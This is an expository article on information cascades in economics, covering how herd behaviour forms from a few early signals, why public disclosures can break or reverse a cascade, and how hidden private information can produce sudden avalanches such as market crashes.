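# Fragility and sudden reversal of information cascades

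## How an information cascade forms and how little it rests on

An information cascade occurs when earlier people's actions make it best for each person to act the same way regardless of their own private evidence. Economists developed the idea to explain why large groups often settle on one choice very quickly and sometimes abandon it just as quickly after a minor piece of news. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, arrived at it independently.

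Older accounts of conformity explain why people converge better than they explain why a consensus can suddenly reverse. People may go along with a majority because it punishes dissenters, because they benefit from matching others (as with driving on the same side of the road), or because they like to fit in. Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out that all of these make a consensus more stable as more people join it. A cascade can form even if nobody cares about fitting in. Each person wants only to choose correctly and reasons properly, using other people's choices as evidence. The resulting consensus can be very large and still rest on two early judgements.

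Banerjee gives an everyday example, which he credits to an anonymous referee. Two restaurants, A and B, are next to each other, and a hundred people know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has one private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person sees this and infers that his hint favoured A. Her own hint favours B, so the two cancel, and she chooses A because it was slightly more likely to be better to begin with. Since she would have chosen A with either hint, the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. All hundred eat at A, although anyone who could see all the hints would be practically certain that B is better.

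Everyone in that queue chose sensibly, but if the second person had followed her own hint, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant, followed his own hint to B, and led the others there. Her choice deprived everyone behind her of her evidence, a loss Banerjee calls the "herd externality." He notes that all hundred people might agree, before they knew their places in the queue, to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

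### The simple binary model

The restaurant example requires people to believe at the start that one restaurant is slightly more likely to be the better one. The 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues does not require this, and a reader can work out its numbers by hand.

People decide in turn whether to adopt something or reject it. Adopting is right in one of two possible states of the world and rejecting is right in the other, and the two states are equally likely at the start. Each person sees what earlier people chose and holds one private signal, a piece of evidence that others cannot see. The signal's precision, p, is the probability that it points to the true state. It is above one half and the same for everyone, so with p = 0.7 each signal is right 70% of the time. Given the state, the signals are independent. A person whose evidence balances exactly tosses a coin.

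The social belief is the probability a person would assign from watching others alone, before using their own signal. The names below come from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of work.

Ann goes first. She has only her signal, so she adopts if it is favourable and rejects if it is not, and anyone watching can infer her signal from her action. Suppose she adopts. With p = 0.7, the social belief that adopting is right is now 0.7.

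Bob goes second. If his signal is favourable, he adopts. If it is unfavourable, it cancels Ann's and leaves his estimate at 0.5, so he tosses the coin. Bob's adoption is therefore decent evidence that his signal was favourable, but not proof.

Carol, third in line, has seen two adoptions. Suppose her own signal is unfavourable. It cancels the favourable signal she attributes to Ann, leaving Bob's adoption, which probably came from a favourable signal. So she adopts, against her own evidence. The Ohio State University lecture notes *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* give her belief as (p + 1)/3, which is above one half for any p above one half. At p = 0.7 it is 0.567, and with a favourable signal it would have been 0.877. She adopts whichever signal she receives, so the cascade starts with her.

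Dan, who is fourth, knows that Carol would have adopted whatever her private signal was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He has the same social belief that she had and a signal of the same quality, so he adopts for the same reason. The fifth person then learns nothing from Dan, and the same reasoning applies to everyone who follows, so the cascade never ends within the model.

If Bob had rejected after Ann adopted, Carol would have known that their signals were opposite. She would have been in Ann's position, and Dan in Bob's. In general, a cascade starts once adoptions outnumber rejections by two, or the reverse, which Ohio State University's notes compare to deuce in tennis. This usually happens quickly. At p = 0.7, a cascade begins with the third person 79% of the time, and the chance that none starts within ten people is about 0.04%. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992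 that the ten-person chance is below 0.1% even when signals are barely better than a coin toss.

"Herd" is a looser term than "cascade" and means a run of people who all act alike from some point on, for any reason. In the simple binary model every cascade produces a herd, but a herd can also form without a cascade, as when people all fear the same punishment.

### A belief that stops growing

How confident should an onlooker be after seeing two adoptions and then a long line of people doing the same? Take p = 0.7. If adopting is right, Ann adopts with probability 0.7. Bob then adopts with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 for a favourable signal plus half of the remaining 0.3 for the coin. Two adoptions therefore occur with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. If adopting is wrong, the same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The two states were equally likely at the start, so the social belief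 after two adoptions is

0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.753.

Carol's adoption adds no information, because she would have adopted in either state and with either signal. The same is true of Dan and everyone after him, so the social belief stays at 0.753 no matter how many people follow.

The consensus rests on very little evidence. Two favourable signals, if public, would justify a belief of 0.845. But Bob may have decided by coin toss, so his choice is weaker evidence than his signal would be, and the whole consensus amounts to about 1.3 private signals. In roughly 27% of the adopt cascades that begin with the third person, Bob's signal was unfavourable and he adopted because of the coin toss. The followers' private evidence accumulates but stays hidden. If a million people have joined an adopt cascade and adopting is wrong, about 700,000 of them hold signals against adopting.

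The ceiling would be low with other numbers too. While the social belief is weaker than one private signal, a person with a contrary signal follows that signal, and others can learn from the choice. Once the social belief is stronger than one signal, people follow it even when their own signals disagree, so their choices reveal nothing new and the social belief stops moving. People therefore stop adding evidence just after the social belief outweighs what one person knows, which is also why a modest public disclosure (evidence released to everyone at once, such as a trial result) can be enough to break a cascade.

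The exact figure depends on the coin rule. If a person in Bob's position always followed his own signal when the evidence was evenly balanced, two adoptions would reveal two favourable signals and the belief would stop at 0.845. If he always copied Ann, the cascade would start with him and the belief would stop at 0.7. Under any of these rules, the belief does not rise as more followers join.

### How often the crowd is right

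The same reasoning gives the probability that the group ends in a correct cascade. When adopting is right, the first two people both adopt with probability p(1 + p)/2 and both reject with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. Otherwise they split and the next pair starts again on the same terms. Restarts change nothing about the relative chances, so the probability of a correct cascade is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

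p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

At p = 0.7 this comes to 0.753, the same as the frozen social belief. The two must match because a careful onlooker's confidence in a cascade should equal the share of such cascades that turn out right.

The table compares this with two other ways of deciding. A person can use only their own signal, or eleven people can share their signals and go with the majority.

| Precision p | Own signal only | Correct cascade, however long | Majority of 11 visible signals |
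|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Watching the actions of an unlimited number of predecessors improves a person's chances of choosing correctly by three to six percentage points. Seeing eleven signals directly helps far more, and with 101 signals at p = 0.7, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. A group that sees every signal may lean the wrong way after a few misleading ones, but a long enough run of contrary signals will correct it. When people see only actions, signals received after a cascade starts stay private, so they can't correct the group.

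In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues measure how much of the gap between p, a person's accuracy using only their own signal, and 1, perfect accuracy, people close by watching others. They close almost none of it when signals are very weak and about 18% at p = 0.7. The share approaches one half, without reaching it, as signals near perfect accuracy. A cascade therefore wastes nearly all of the potential gain when evidence is weak, which is when people would benefit most from pooling what they know.

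### The same evidence in a different order

Because the first few actions determine what later people do, the order in which signals arrive can matter more than the signals themselves. If two of four people have favourable signals and two have unfavourable ones, anybody who saw all four would have no reason to lean either way.

If the favourable signals come first, Ann and Bob adopt, Carol and Dan follow them against their own evidence, and everyone afterwards adopts. If the unfavourable signals come first, all four reject and so does everyone afterwards. If the signals alternate, starting with a favourable one, Ann adopts and Bob tosses his coin. If it comes up "adopt", a permanent adopt cascade begins, based on one signal and one coin toss. If it comes up "reject", the two choices cancel out and Carol decides as if she were first. Because of this path dependence, as economists call it,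 two towns with the same evidence, spread among the same kinds of people, can end up with opposite, unanimous customs.

Some evidence suggests that real choices behave like this. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment, published by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in 2006, in which people could see what earlier visitors had chosen before downloading songs. The experimenters ran several such music markets separately, and a song's popularity in one was only weakly correlated with its popularity in another. This fits path dependence well, but it is weaker evidence for cascades in particular, since people may also download a popular song simply to have heard what others are hearing.

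### What the result depends on

Cascades can form without some of the model's assumptions, though others matter much more. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992 that a running tally of adoptions minus rejections works just as well as the whole history, so a sales figure could set off a cascade among people who never watch one another. Under mild conditions, a cascade also starts eventually with any finite number of possible signals, not just two, though it may take more than two matching actions.

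Cascades form partly because people have few actions to choose from. If the only choices are "adopt" and "reject", a person who is 57% sure and a person who is 88% sure do the same thing, and others can't tell them apart. If each person instead announced an exact probability, Ann would say 0.7, and Bob would say 0.845 or 0.5 depending on his signal. Everyone could work out Bob's signal from his number, and likewise for each person after him. No cascade could form, and the group would converge on the truth. Many real decisions are closer to adopt-or-reject, such as a surgeon's decision whether to operate or a voter's choice of one candidate.

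Adding a few options does not reliably fix the problem. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues model people choosing from evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the truth. At p = 0.7, adding a middle option to the original two makes the problem worse. Ann now picks the middle whatever her signal, because it protects her from a large error, and everyone copies her even though her choice carries no information. With five options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. But with very weak signals (p = 0.51), going from three options to 49 brings no improvement.

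Banerjee's model is only an apparent exception to the rule about fine-grained actions. People in the model can choose any point on a line, but only some of them have a signal, and each signal is either exactly right or worthless. A choice is rewarded only if it hits the one correct point, so nobody gains by shifting their choice slightly towards their own evidence, and wrong cascades form even though the options are unlimited.

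In the binary model, no one's private evidence is strong enough to outweigh the social belief once a cascade has begun. Economists call signals bounded when there is a limit to how far any one of them can move a person towards certainty, and unbounded when arbitrarily strong ones sometimes occur. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that herds on the wrong action can arise only if signals are bounded. With unbounded signals, someone eventually arrives who knows enough to defy the crowd, and because everyone understands this, they also learn from seeing no one defy it.

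Their paper also separated herds from cascades more sharply than earlier work had. In their setting a herd must form, but a cascade in the strict sense might never form. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives an example in which a signal can take any value on a scale and can move a person's belief from even odds to no lower than 1/3 and no higher than 3/5. As the run of identical actions grows, fewer and fewer signals would make the next person act differently, but some always would. Each action reveals a little less than the one before it, and the social belief approaches a limit short of certainty without reaching it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this a limit cascade and regard its practical consequences as essentially the same, since the group can still settle on the wrong action for good. They add that no data could distinguish a world with extremely rare, extremely strong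 signals from a world with none. That seems right for applied purposes, although the rarity of strong signals will affect how long a mistake lasts.

The model also requires people to know how the cascade arose. Carol has to know that Ann had only a signal to go on and that Bob might have tossed a coin, and Dan has to know that Carol would have adopted whatever her own signal. Banerjee explicitly assumes that everyone reasons correctly and that everyone knows that everyone does. Only people who understand how the cascade arose will see a million adopters and still put the probability at 0.753. Someone who treated each adoption as an independent judgement would put it above 0.999 after ten. This error is called naive herding, and how far real people make it has to be tested by experiment.

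## Why one public signal can break a cascade

In the running example, where each private signal is right 70% of the time, a follower who joins an adopt cascade against her own signal is only 57% sure that adopting is right. One more signal against adopting, about as accurate as her own, would make her reject.

Followers in a cascade can't see one another's contrary signals, so those signals can't supply the evidence needed to break it. A public disclosure reaches everyone, so each doubtful follower can add it to her own contrary signal.

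In their 2024 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if a public signal of the same quality as one person's private signal would, with positive probability, break it. A cascade breaks when the next person's action depends on her own signal again. The definition includes "with positive probability" because a public signal that agrees with the cascade won't break it. A broken cascade reverses only if people then settle on the opposite action, which the definition doesn't require.

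In a later revision of the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues add a broader term that also covers groups that may not be in a cascade. They call an outcome sensitive if a public disclosure is more likely to change what a person does than it would be in a group that learned efficiently from its members. People who know that their group learns badly have good reason to give new evidence more weight.

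### The proof

In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a public signal weaker than one private signal can break a long-lasting cascade, a slightly stronger result than the definition requires. Everyone in an adopt cascade knows that it began either because Ann and Bob both had favourable signals or because only Ann did and Bob tossed a coin. Suppose that a public signal against adopting arrives, slightly less reliable than a private one, and that the next person's own signal is also unfavourable.

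Suppose the next person's own signal is unfavourable. If Ann and Bob both had favourable signals, the evidence is two for and almost two against, a tiny lean towards adopting. If Bob adopted on a coin toss, his signal was unfavourable too, and the evidence is heavily against. She can't tell which of these happened, but the second is likely enough to outweigh the tiny lean, so she rejects. She would have adopted with a favourable signal, so her action depends on her signal and the cascade has broken, regardless of how many people had followed it.

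With the coin rule, a contrary disclosure breaks the cascade if its precision is above (p + 1)/3. At p = 0.7 this threshold is 0.567, so a report that is right only 57% of the time would be enough.

This figure, like the social belief, depends on the coin rule. If a person in Bob's position always follows his own signal when the evidence balances, only a contrary disclosure at least as good as one private signal will break the cascade. If he always copies Ann, any contrary disclosure, however weak, will break it. One contrary public signal of the same quality as a private one is enough under all three rules, which is why the survey's definition uses a signal of that quality.

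### Breaking without reversing

Suppose that a thousand people have followed Ann and Bob, and then a public signal with precision 0.7 comes out against adopting. If adopting is right, such a signal appears with probability 0.3, and if adopting is wrong, with probability 0.7. The social belief, which had stood at 0.753, becomes

(0.753 × 0.3) / (0.753 × 0.3 + 0.247 × 0.7) = 0.567.

Eve, who is next, now uses her own signal. If it is favourable, her belief goes back up to 0.753 and she adopts. Everyone can infer her signal from her action, so the person after her also starts from 0.753. This is above 0.7, so the adopt cascade resumes.

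If Eve's signal is unfavourable, her belief falls to 0.359 and she rejects. Frank, who follows her, starts from 0.359. If his signal is favourable, his belief rises to 0.567 and he adopts, so the next person starts from 0.567, as Eve did. If his signal is unfavourable, his belief falls to 0.194 and he rejects. A reject cascade then begins, because even a favourable signal would raise the next person's belief only to 0.359.

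Reversal therefore takes two unfavourable signals in a row, and an unfavourable signal followed by a favourable one restarts the process. Write u for the probability that a signal is unfavourable and R for the probability that the group ends in a reject cascade. Then

R = u² + u(1 − u)R, which gives R = u² / (1 − u + u²).

If the old cascade was wrong, u is 0.7 and R is 0.49/0.79, or 0.62. If it was right, u is 0.3 and R is 0.09/0.79, or 0.11. After the disclosure, the probability that the old cascade was wrong is 0.433 and the probability that it was right is 0.567, so the overall chance of reversal is

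0.433 × 0.62 + 0.567 × 0.11 = 0.33.

After the break, the group switches to the opposite consensus with probability exactly one third, for any signal precision. In the other two thirds of cases, it returns to its old consensus. The group usually settles quickly. At p = 0.7, it does so within two people 79% of the time.

If the group returns to the old consensus, its belief in that consensus is again 0.753, as it was before the disclosure. If the group reverses, the probability that the new consensus is right is slightly higher, at 0.806.

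These figures assume that the disclosure went against the cascade. Before its direction is known, there is about a 40% chance that it will contradict the cascade and so break it, and about a 13% chance that it will lead to a reversal. A cascade is therefore fragile in the sense that one modest disclosure can overturn the consensus, even though the next one probably won't.

### Early disclosures and late ones

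In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that disclosing public evidence before the first person decides can leave some people worse off. The disclosure gives each person a little more evidence, but it can also make earlier people's actions less informative, and that loss can outweigh the gain.

They show this with an example in which private signals are low, middling or high, and the public signal is barely informative, right 51% of the time. Adopting costs 0.555 and pays 1 if adopting is the right choice. Without a public signal, the first person rejects only on a low private signal. An unfavourable public signal is just enough to make her reject on a middling one too, so the second person can no longer tell from her rejection whether her private signal was low or middling. His expected gain falls by about a quarter, from 0.0425 to 0.0311.

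The survey describes the harm in the simple binary model, where it is easier to see. If the public signal is slightly more precise than a private one, Ann follows it whatever her own signal is, and so does everyone after her. The consensus then rests on one signal, when it could have rested on the judgements of at least two people.

Once a cascade has begun, a disclosure no longer has this drawback. Followers' actions already carry no information, so a disclosure can't make them less informative, and everyone still to decide should welcome it. The table shows how the probability that the group ends up on the right action depends on when a single disclosure arrives, for p = 0.7. Without a disclosure, that probability is 0.753.

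| Precision of the disclosure | Released before the first person | Released after a cascade has begun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.780 | 0.811 |
| 0.70 | 0.753 | 0.835 |
| 0.71 | 0.710 | 0.837 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.871 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

An early disclosure with precision 0.71 leaves the group four percentage points worse off, while the same disclosure made later leaves it eight points better off. The later disclosure does better because Ann and Bob have already revealed something about their own signals, and because a disclosure that contradicts the cascade makes people use their own signals again. Timing stops mattering once the disclosure is precise enough to settle the question by itself, as it is at 0.90.

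Early release does harm here only if the disclosure's precision is between 0.70 and 0.753. The three-signal example shows that the harmful range can lie elsewhere in other set-ups, so this result is not a general argument for withholding evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues doubted only that health authorities should hurry to publish sketchy findings, and they cited oat bran as an example. It became suddenly popular after early reports that it lowered cholesterol. A new study contradicted those reports and ended the fad, but a later one found oat bran moderately effective. The researchers expected compelling evidence, such as the evidence on smoking, to benefit everyone whenever it came out.

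### When disclosures keep arriving

A single public disclosure fairly often fails to break a wrong cascade, but repeated disclosures are much more effective. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated a line of 1,000 people with p = 0.75. Before each person's turn, there was a small chance that a signal of the same quality would become public. Without any disclosures, the probability that the thousandth person was in a correct cascade was 0.81. It rose to 0.86 with an average of one disclosure per thousand people, and to 0.98 with ten. They also proved that the group eventually settles on the right action if the disclosures are independent and the chance of one does not approach zero.

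Repeated disclosures also make the consensus harder to break. In the cascade at p = 0.7, a first disclosure that supports the consensus raises the belief from 0.753 to 0.877. A contrary disclosure then brings it back only to 0.753, which is still above 0.7, so the cascade holds and no longer meets the definition of fragile. In the 1992 simulation with noisier signals (p = 0.65) and ten releases per thousand people, the favourable signals that people could see or infer outnumbered the unfavourable ones by 4.6 on average when adopting was right. Without releases, the lead can never exceed two. An old consensus that has survived several independent public tests is therefore much sturdier than an untested one of the same age and size.

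The disclosures have to be independent of what the group is doing, and many are not. For example, customers review the products they buy, and surgeons report on the operations they perform. The later version of the survey describes a model by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011) in which everyone can see how earlier choices turned out. One option pays 1 or −1, and the other pays 2 or −2. If the first soon proves to pay 1 and the second looks unpromising, people may stay with the first and never find out that the second pays 2. Bikhchandani and colleagues also report a result by Le, Subramanian and Berry (2016) that more precise reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely, because an accurate favorable review of one option can lead people to stop trying the other too soon.

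Real cases seldom show clearly whether a disclosure broke a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) cite a New Mexico village where the share of 84 growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The researchers offer this as a possible wrong cascade that corrected itself. It is equally possible that the villagers tried the corn and disliked it, which would not require a cascade.

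### When the truth itself may have changed

In the cases so far, the right action stays the same. If people suspect that it has changed, that suspicion can break a cascade even without new evidence.

Bikhchandani and colleagues gave an example with very accurate private signals (p = 0.9). After a hundred people have acted, there is a 10% chance that the state of the world is redrawn at random. Half of those redraws would give the same state, so the chance that the right action has changed is 5%. People know these odds, but they can't see whether a redraw happened or what the result was.

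By then an adopt cascade is almost certainly either under way or excluded by a reject cascade, and the two are equally likely. In an adopt cascade, the belief that adopting is right is 0.940. The possible change lowers it to 0.896, just below the precision of one private signal, so person 101 follows her own signal. If she and person 102 both have unfavourable signals, the cascade reverses. That happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 if adopting is still right and 0.9 × 0.9 if it is not:

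0.896 × 0.01 + 0.104 × 0.81 = 0.0935.

Reject cascades work the same way, so the group changes its behaviour at least 9.35% of the time, although the right action changes only 5% of the time. Including longer routes to reversal, in which signals first cancel out, brings the total to about 10.3%. If everyone could see all earlier signals, the group's behaviour would change almost exactly 5% of the time.

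The 1992 paper calls these changes fads and describes them as "seemingly whimsical," but most of them are improvements in this example. Of the 9.35 percentage points, about 3.8 come from cases where the right action changed. Another 4.7 come from cases where the old cascade had been wrong all along, and the suspicion of change gave people a chance to find out. Less than one point comes from groups abandoning an action that was still right.

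The result also depends on the numbers, because a suspected change breaks the cascade only if its probability is above p(1 − p)/2. At p = 0.9 that threshold is 4.5%, so the example's 5% is just above it. At p = 0.7 the threshold is 10.5%, and a 5% suspicion would lower the belief only from 0.753 to 0.728, leaving the cascade intact.

Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, replaced the single possible change with a small chance of change, ε, after every person's decision. A cascade then goes stale. Its followers add no information, while the early actions on which it rests become less and less relevant. With each person who passes, the gap between the social belief and one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Once the belief falls to the precision of one private signal, the next person uses her own signal again. The longest a cascade can last is

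log(1 − 2p(1 − p)) / log(1 − 2ε).

At p = 0.7, a 1% chance of change per person (ε) limits any cascade to fewer than 27 people, and a 0.1% chance limits it to about 270. More precise signals lower the limit because the belief doesn't have to fall as far before one signal can outweigh it. If ε is at least p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.7, a single action never starts a cascade because old actions lose their relevance too quickly.

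A stale cascade can break here without a disclosure or a dissenter, but it often restarts immediately. At p = 0.7, the first person to use her own signal again has about a 58% chance of finding that it agrees with the old consensus. If it does, the cascade restarts and onlookers see no interruption.

Huang (2022) proved in *Action Volatility in a Changing World* that, over long periods in this kind of model, people's actions change less often than their private signals but more often than the truth. With a 1% chance of change and signals that are right 80% of the time, the truth changes on average once every 100 periods and signals change about once every three. The average time between changes of action is between three and 44 periods. Some of the extra changes in action are brief flips back and forth, but actions still changed more often than the truth when Huang left out consecutive changes.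 In a simulation of 100,000 periods, with p = 0.75 and a 5% chance of change, she counted about 8,150 changes of action and 5,100 changes in the truth.

Cascades don't cause all of this volatility, so frequent swings in opinion are poor evidence that a group has been in cascades. Huang also compared groups that see only past actions with groups that see all past signals, which can't fall into cascades. With p = 0.6 and a 1% chance of change, the groups that saw every signal changed their actions about 50% more often, because they kept responding to noisy signals while the others were stuck in cascades. With very precise signals and a truth that changed fairly often, the groups that saw only actions could be the ones that changed more.

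People can also learn less from the crowd when the truth may change. *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2022) studies people who see a sample of past actions and then decide whether to pay for evidence of their own. A society stays responsive only if some people keep acting on fresh evidence, which limits how much they can rely on others. The effect is large no matter how unlikely a change is, and the consensus still lags behind the truth after each change.

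### When signals are very unequal

The argument for fragility compares a disclosure with "one person's signal", which is a clear standard only if everyone's signals are about equally accurate. Suppose Ann is an expert whose signal is right 90% of the time, the others' signals are right 70% of the time, and everyone knows this. The others all follow Ann, so the public belief that she is right stays at 0.9. A contrary public signal that is 70% accurate lowers that belief to 0.794, which is still above 0.7, so the cascade survives. A second such signal lowers the belief to 0.623 and breaks the cascade. A single contrary disclosure as accurate as Ann's signal would also have broken it.

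In the later version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues state a general limit they call the Two-Signal Principle. Under suitable conditions, the social belief never contains as much evidence as two of the strongest private signals anyone could receive. The consensus must therefore be weak if the strongest possible signal is modest, but if a few people might hold very strong evidence, the limit is high and we can infer little from it about how much evidence a particular consensus contains.

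Rare, strong signals also make the length of a run informative. Suppose the usual cascade starts with a belief of 0.753 that adopting is right, and each later person has a 1% chance of knowing the truth for certain. If adopting were wrong, one of them would eventually refuse. After 58 adoptions in a row, a single ordinary contrary disclosure can no longer break the cascade. After 500, the belief is about 0.998. A long consensus is therefore real evidence in a field where some members can check the answer directly and would act on what they found.

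### When followers don't know that the cascade is thin

Followers who reason correctly respond to a weak disclosure because they know how little information the consensus contains. A follower prone to naive herding instead counts ten adoptions as ten pieces of evidence. If her own signal is unfavourable, she would need nine contrary disclosures of the same quality just to reach even odds, and one more for each further adoption.

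In real groups, some people probably act without looking at others at all. In a model by Bohren (2016), which Bikhchandani and colleagues review, nobody can tell who looked at earlier choices and who acted independently. If everyone knows roughly how common copying is, the independent actions break wrong cascades, and those who watch others eventually choose correctly. If people badly underestimate how common it is, they read too much into a chance majority, which then tends to grow.

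Uncertainty about how well informed earlier people were can have a similar effect. The survey describes a model by Chen (2021) in which people know how good their own signals are but not how good anyone else's are, and they guard against the worst case. Someone considering leaving the consensus worries that the people before her were very well informed. If she stays, the most she risks is ignoring her own noisy signal, so she stays. Cascades in this model can therefore persist even when private signals are sometimes arbitrarily strong, although such signals would rule cascades out if people knew the quality of everyone's signals.

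Overconfidence works against cascades. In a model by Bernardo and Welch (2001), some people overrate their own signals and act on them when they would do better to follow the crowd. Their choices reveal their signals, which would have stayed hidden if they had followed the crowd, and this helps people later in the line choose better. If the first ten people all overrated their signals enough to ignore one another, everyone after them could infer ten signals, whereas an ordinary cascade reveals fewer than two.

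## Hidden private information and sudden avalanches

A small shock can also overturn a consensus by bringing out a large amount of private evidence that had not shown in anyone's behaviour. This sudden shift is called an informational avalanche. Until the shock comes, most members of the group have no good reason to act on what they know. A thin cascade, by contrast, breaks because the group has learned so little from its members.

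### A hundred people in a wrong cascade

Suppose a hundred people decide in turn, each with a signal that is right 70% of the time. Adopting is wrong, but Ann and Bob adopt and the other 98 follow them. About 69 of those 98 hold signals against adopting, and about 29 in favour. The social belief in adopting remains 0.753, as it was after Bob adopted.

Suppose the same contrary public signal lowers the belief in adopting to 0.567, and people who have already adopted can change their minds. If they reconsider one at a time, two contrary private signals in a row lower the belief to 0.194 and again start a reject cascade. The group may therefore switch after using only two of its 98 hidden signals.

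If all 98 reconsider at the same moment, nobody can copy anybody else. Each follower starts from 0.567, which a single signal can outweigh, so about 69 switch to rejecting and about 29 don't. Everyone can count them. Opposite signals cancel, which leaves a net balance of about 40 against adopting, and each of those multiplies the odds in favour by 3/7. The old belief of 0.753 amounts to odds of 3.05 to 1, so even without counting the public signal the new odds are

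3.05 × (3/7)⁴⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The remaining 29 then switch too, because the belief has gone from 0.753 in favour to near certainty against. This hardly depends on luck, since the net balance of signals against will nearly always be above 20, and a balance of 21 would already put the odds in favour below one in ten million. Even if only ten followers revealed their signals, seven against and three in favour, the belief would fall to 0.09.

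In both versions, adoption falls from 100% to almost nothing after the same modest disclosure. The new consensus has about a one in five chance of being wrong when people reconsider in turn, and practically none when they reconsider together. An outsider who sees only how many people switched can't tell these cases apart, and so can't judge from the size of a swing how much evidence produced it.

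A mass release of signals can also restore the old consensus. If adopting had been right, about 69 of the followers would have held favourable signals, and a simultaneous count would have made everyone sure that it was. After the contrary disclosure, the old cascade has a 43% chance of being wrong, so a simultaneous count reverses it 43% of the time. When followers reconsider one at a time, they reverse it a third of the time, sometimes in error.

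### A market crash in four phases

Lee (1998), in *Market Crashes and Informational Avalanches*, used this idea to explain why share prices sometimes collapse without news large enough to account for it. For this to happen, something must first keep traders from acting on their signals, and in Lee's model it is the cost of trading.

Romano (2009) describes the model in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, a review of the field. One new trader arrives each round with a private signal about an asset's value, and signals vary in strength. A market maker, the dealer who quotes the price, bases it on what earlier trades have revealed. Traders can trade any amount, immediately or later, but each pays a fixed cost on their first trade. They start with none of the asset, so they trade only to profit from what they know.

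That profit is larger when the trader's signal is stronger, and it shrinks as the public evidence becomes more precise. Once it falls below the fixed cost, the trader waits. Traders with weaker signals stop trading first, while those with very strong signals may continue. Economists call this a partial cascade because only some traders are ignoring their signals.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a share is worth either 1 or 0, trading one share costs 0.08, and most signals are right 70% of the time. Traders can sell borrowed shares. At a price of 0.5, a trader with an unfavourable signal thinks that the share is worth 0.3, so she sells for an expected gain of 0.2 before the trading cost. At a price of 0.95, the same signal lowers her estimate only to 0.89, and the expected gain of 0.06 doesn't cover the cost. A trader with a favourable signal would gain even less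 by buying. Both stay out of the market, so nobody can tell which signal each of them has.

Lee divides a crash into four phases, and these numbers fit all of them.

*Boom.* Several early traders have favourable signals and buy. Each purchase reveals a signal, so the price climbs.

The cascade occurs in the *euphoria* phase, when the price reaches 0.95 and traders with ordinary signals stop trading. Romano points out that trading volume is low in this phase, despite its name. Suppose the share is worthless and 50 traders arrive during this phase. About 35 of them have unfavourable signals, but the price does not reflect those signals.

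The trigger is a trader who arrives with an unfavourable signal that is right 95% of the time. She thinks the share is worth 0.5, so she sells, and the price falls to 0.5.

The panic starts at a price of 0.5, when all 50 waiting traders expect to gain 0.2 by trading. In the next round 35 sell and 15 buy, which reveals a net 20 unfavourable signals, and the price drops almost to zero in an avalanche.

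The trigger alone justified a fall from 0.95 to 0.5, and the rest of the fall came from evidence that traders already held. If the share had been worth 1, about 35 of the waiting traders would have bought, and the price would soon have recovered to nearly 1. The model also explains why prices often stay low for a long time after a crash, since the new price reflects much more evidence than the old one did. It does not explain why markets crash more often than they leap upwards, because the same mechanism can produce sudden rises equally well.

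Romano's main criticism is that the market maker behaves implausibly. The market maker can't change his price during a round, however many orders arrive, and he ignores what they imply. A sensible dealer would cut the price after the first few sales, and the flood of trades would probably never happen. The hundred-person example depends on a similar condition, because the followers' signals are fully revealed only if people act before they can respond to one another.

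### Doubts hidden by routine

In *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, Caplin and Leahy (1994) describe how evidence can build up without a trading cost. Their model has three stages. First, routine behaviour keeps information of common interest private. Then some people's private information reaches a threshold at which they change what they do, which reveals it to everyone else. Finally, the others react. The paper mainly applies the model to investment by firms in an industry, and also outlines applications to the international debt crisis, bank runs and political upheavals.

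Routine hides doubts because a firm that carries on looks the same from outside whether it is enthusiastic or close to giving up. Suppose a hundred firms start similar projects based on the same idea. Each is 90% confident the idea is sound and gets one private test result a month, which is right 70% of the time. A firm stops when it thinks the idea is more likely to be bad than good, which takes at least three bad results. If the idea is bad, about 49 firms will have had two bad results after two months, but all hundred will still be going. In the third month, about 34 will stop at once. If the idea were good, only about three would. After seeing so many stop, even a firm with three good results, which had been 99% confident, knows it should stop too.

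This crash needs no outside trigger. As Bikhchandani and colleagues note, firms in Caplin and Leahy's model keep receiving signals, so by the end they practically know the truth and wrong cascades do not occur. It is therefore hard to call the crash a lucky correction of a mistake. The cost is the money firms spend while everyone's doubts are private.

The option to wait can prolong the silence. A firm that has just had its third bad result might prefer to wait another month and see whether others stop. If every such firm waits, none learns anything from the others, but if they all stop immediately, any one of them would have done better to wait and watch. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that this usually rules out an equilibrium in which everyone with the same evidence chooses the same time to act. In some models, people therefore choose when to act partly at random.

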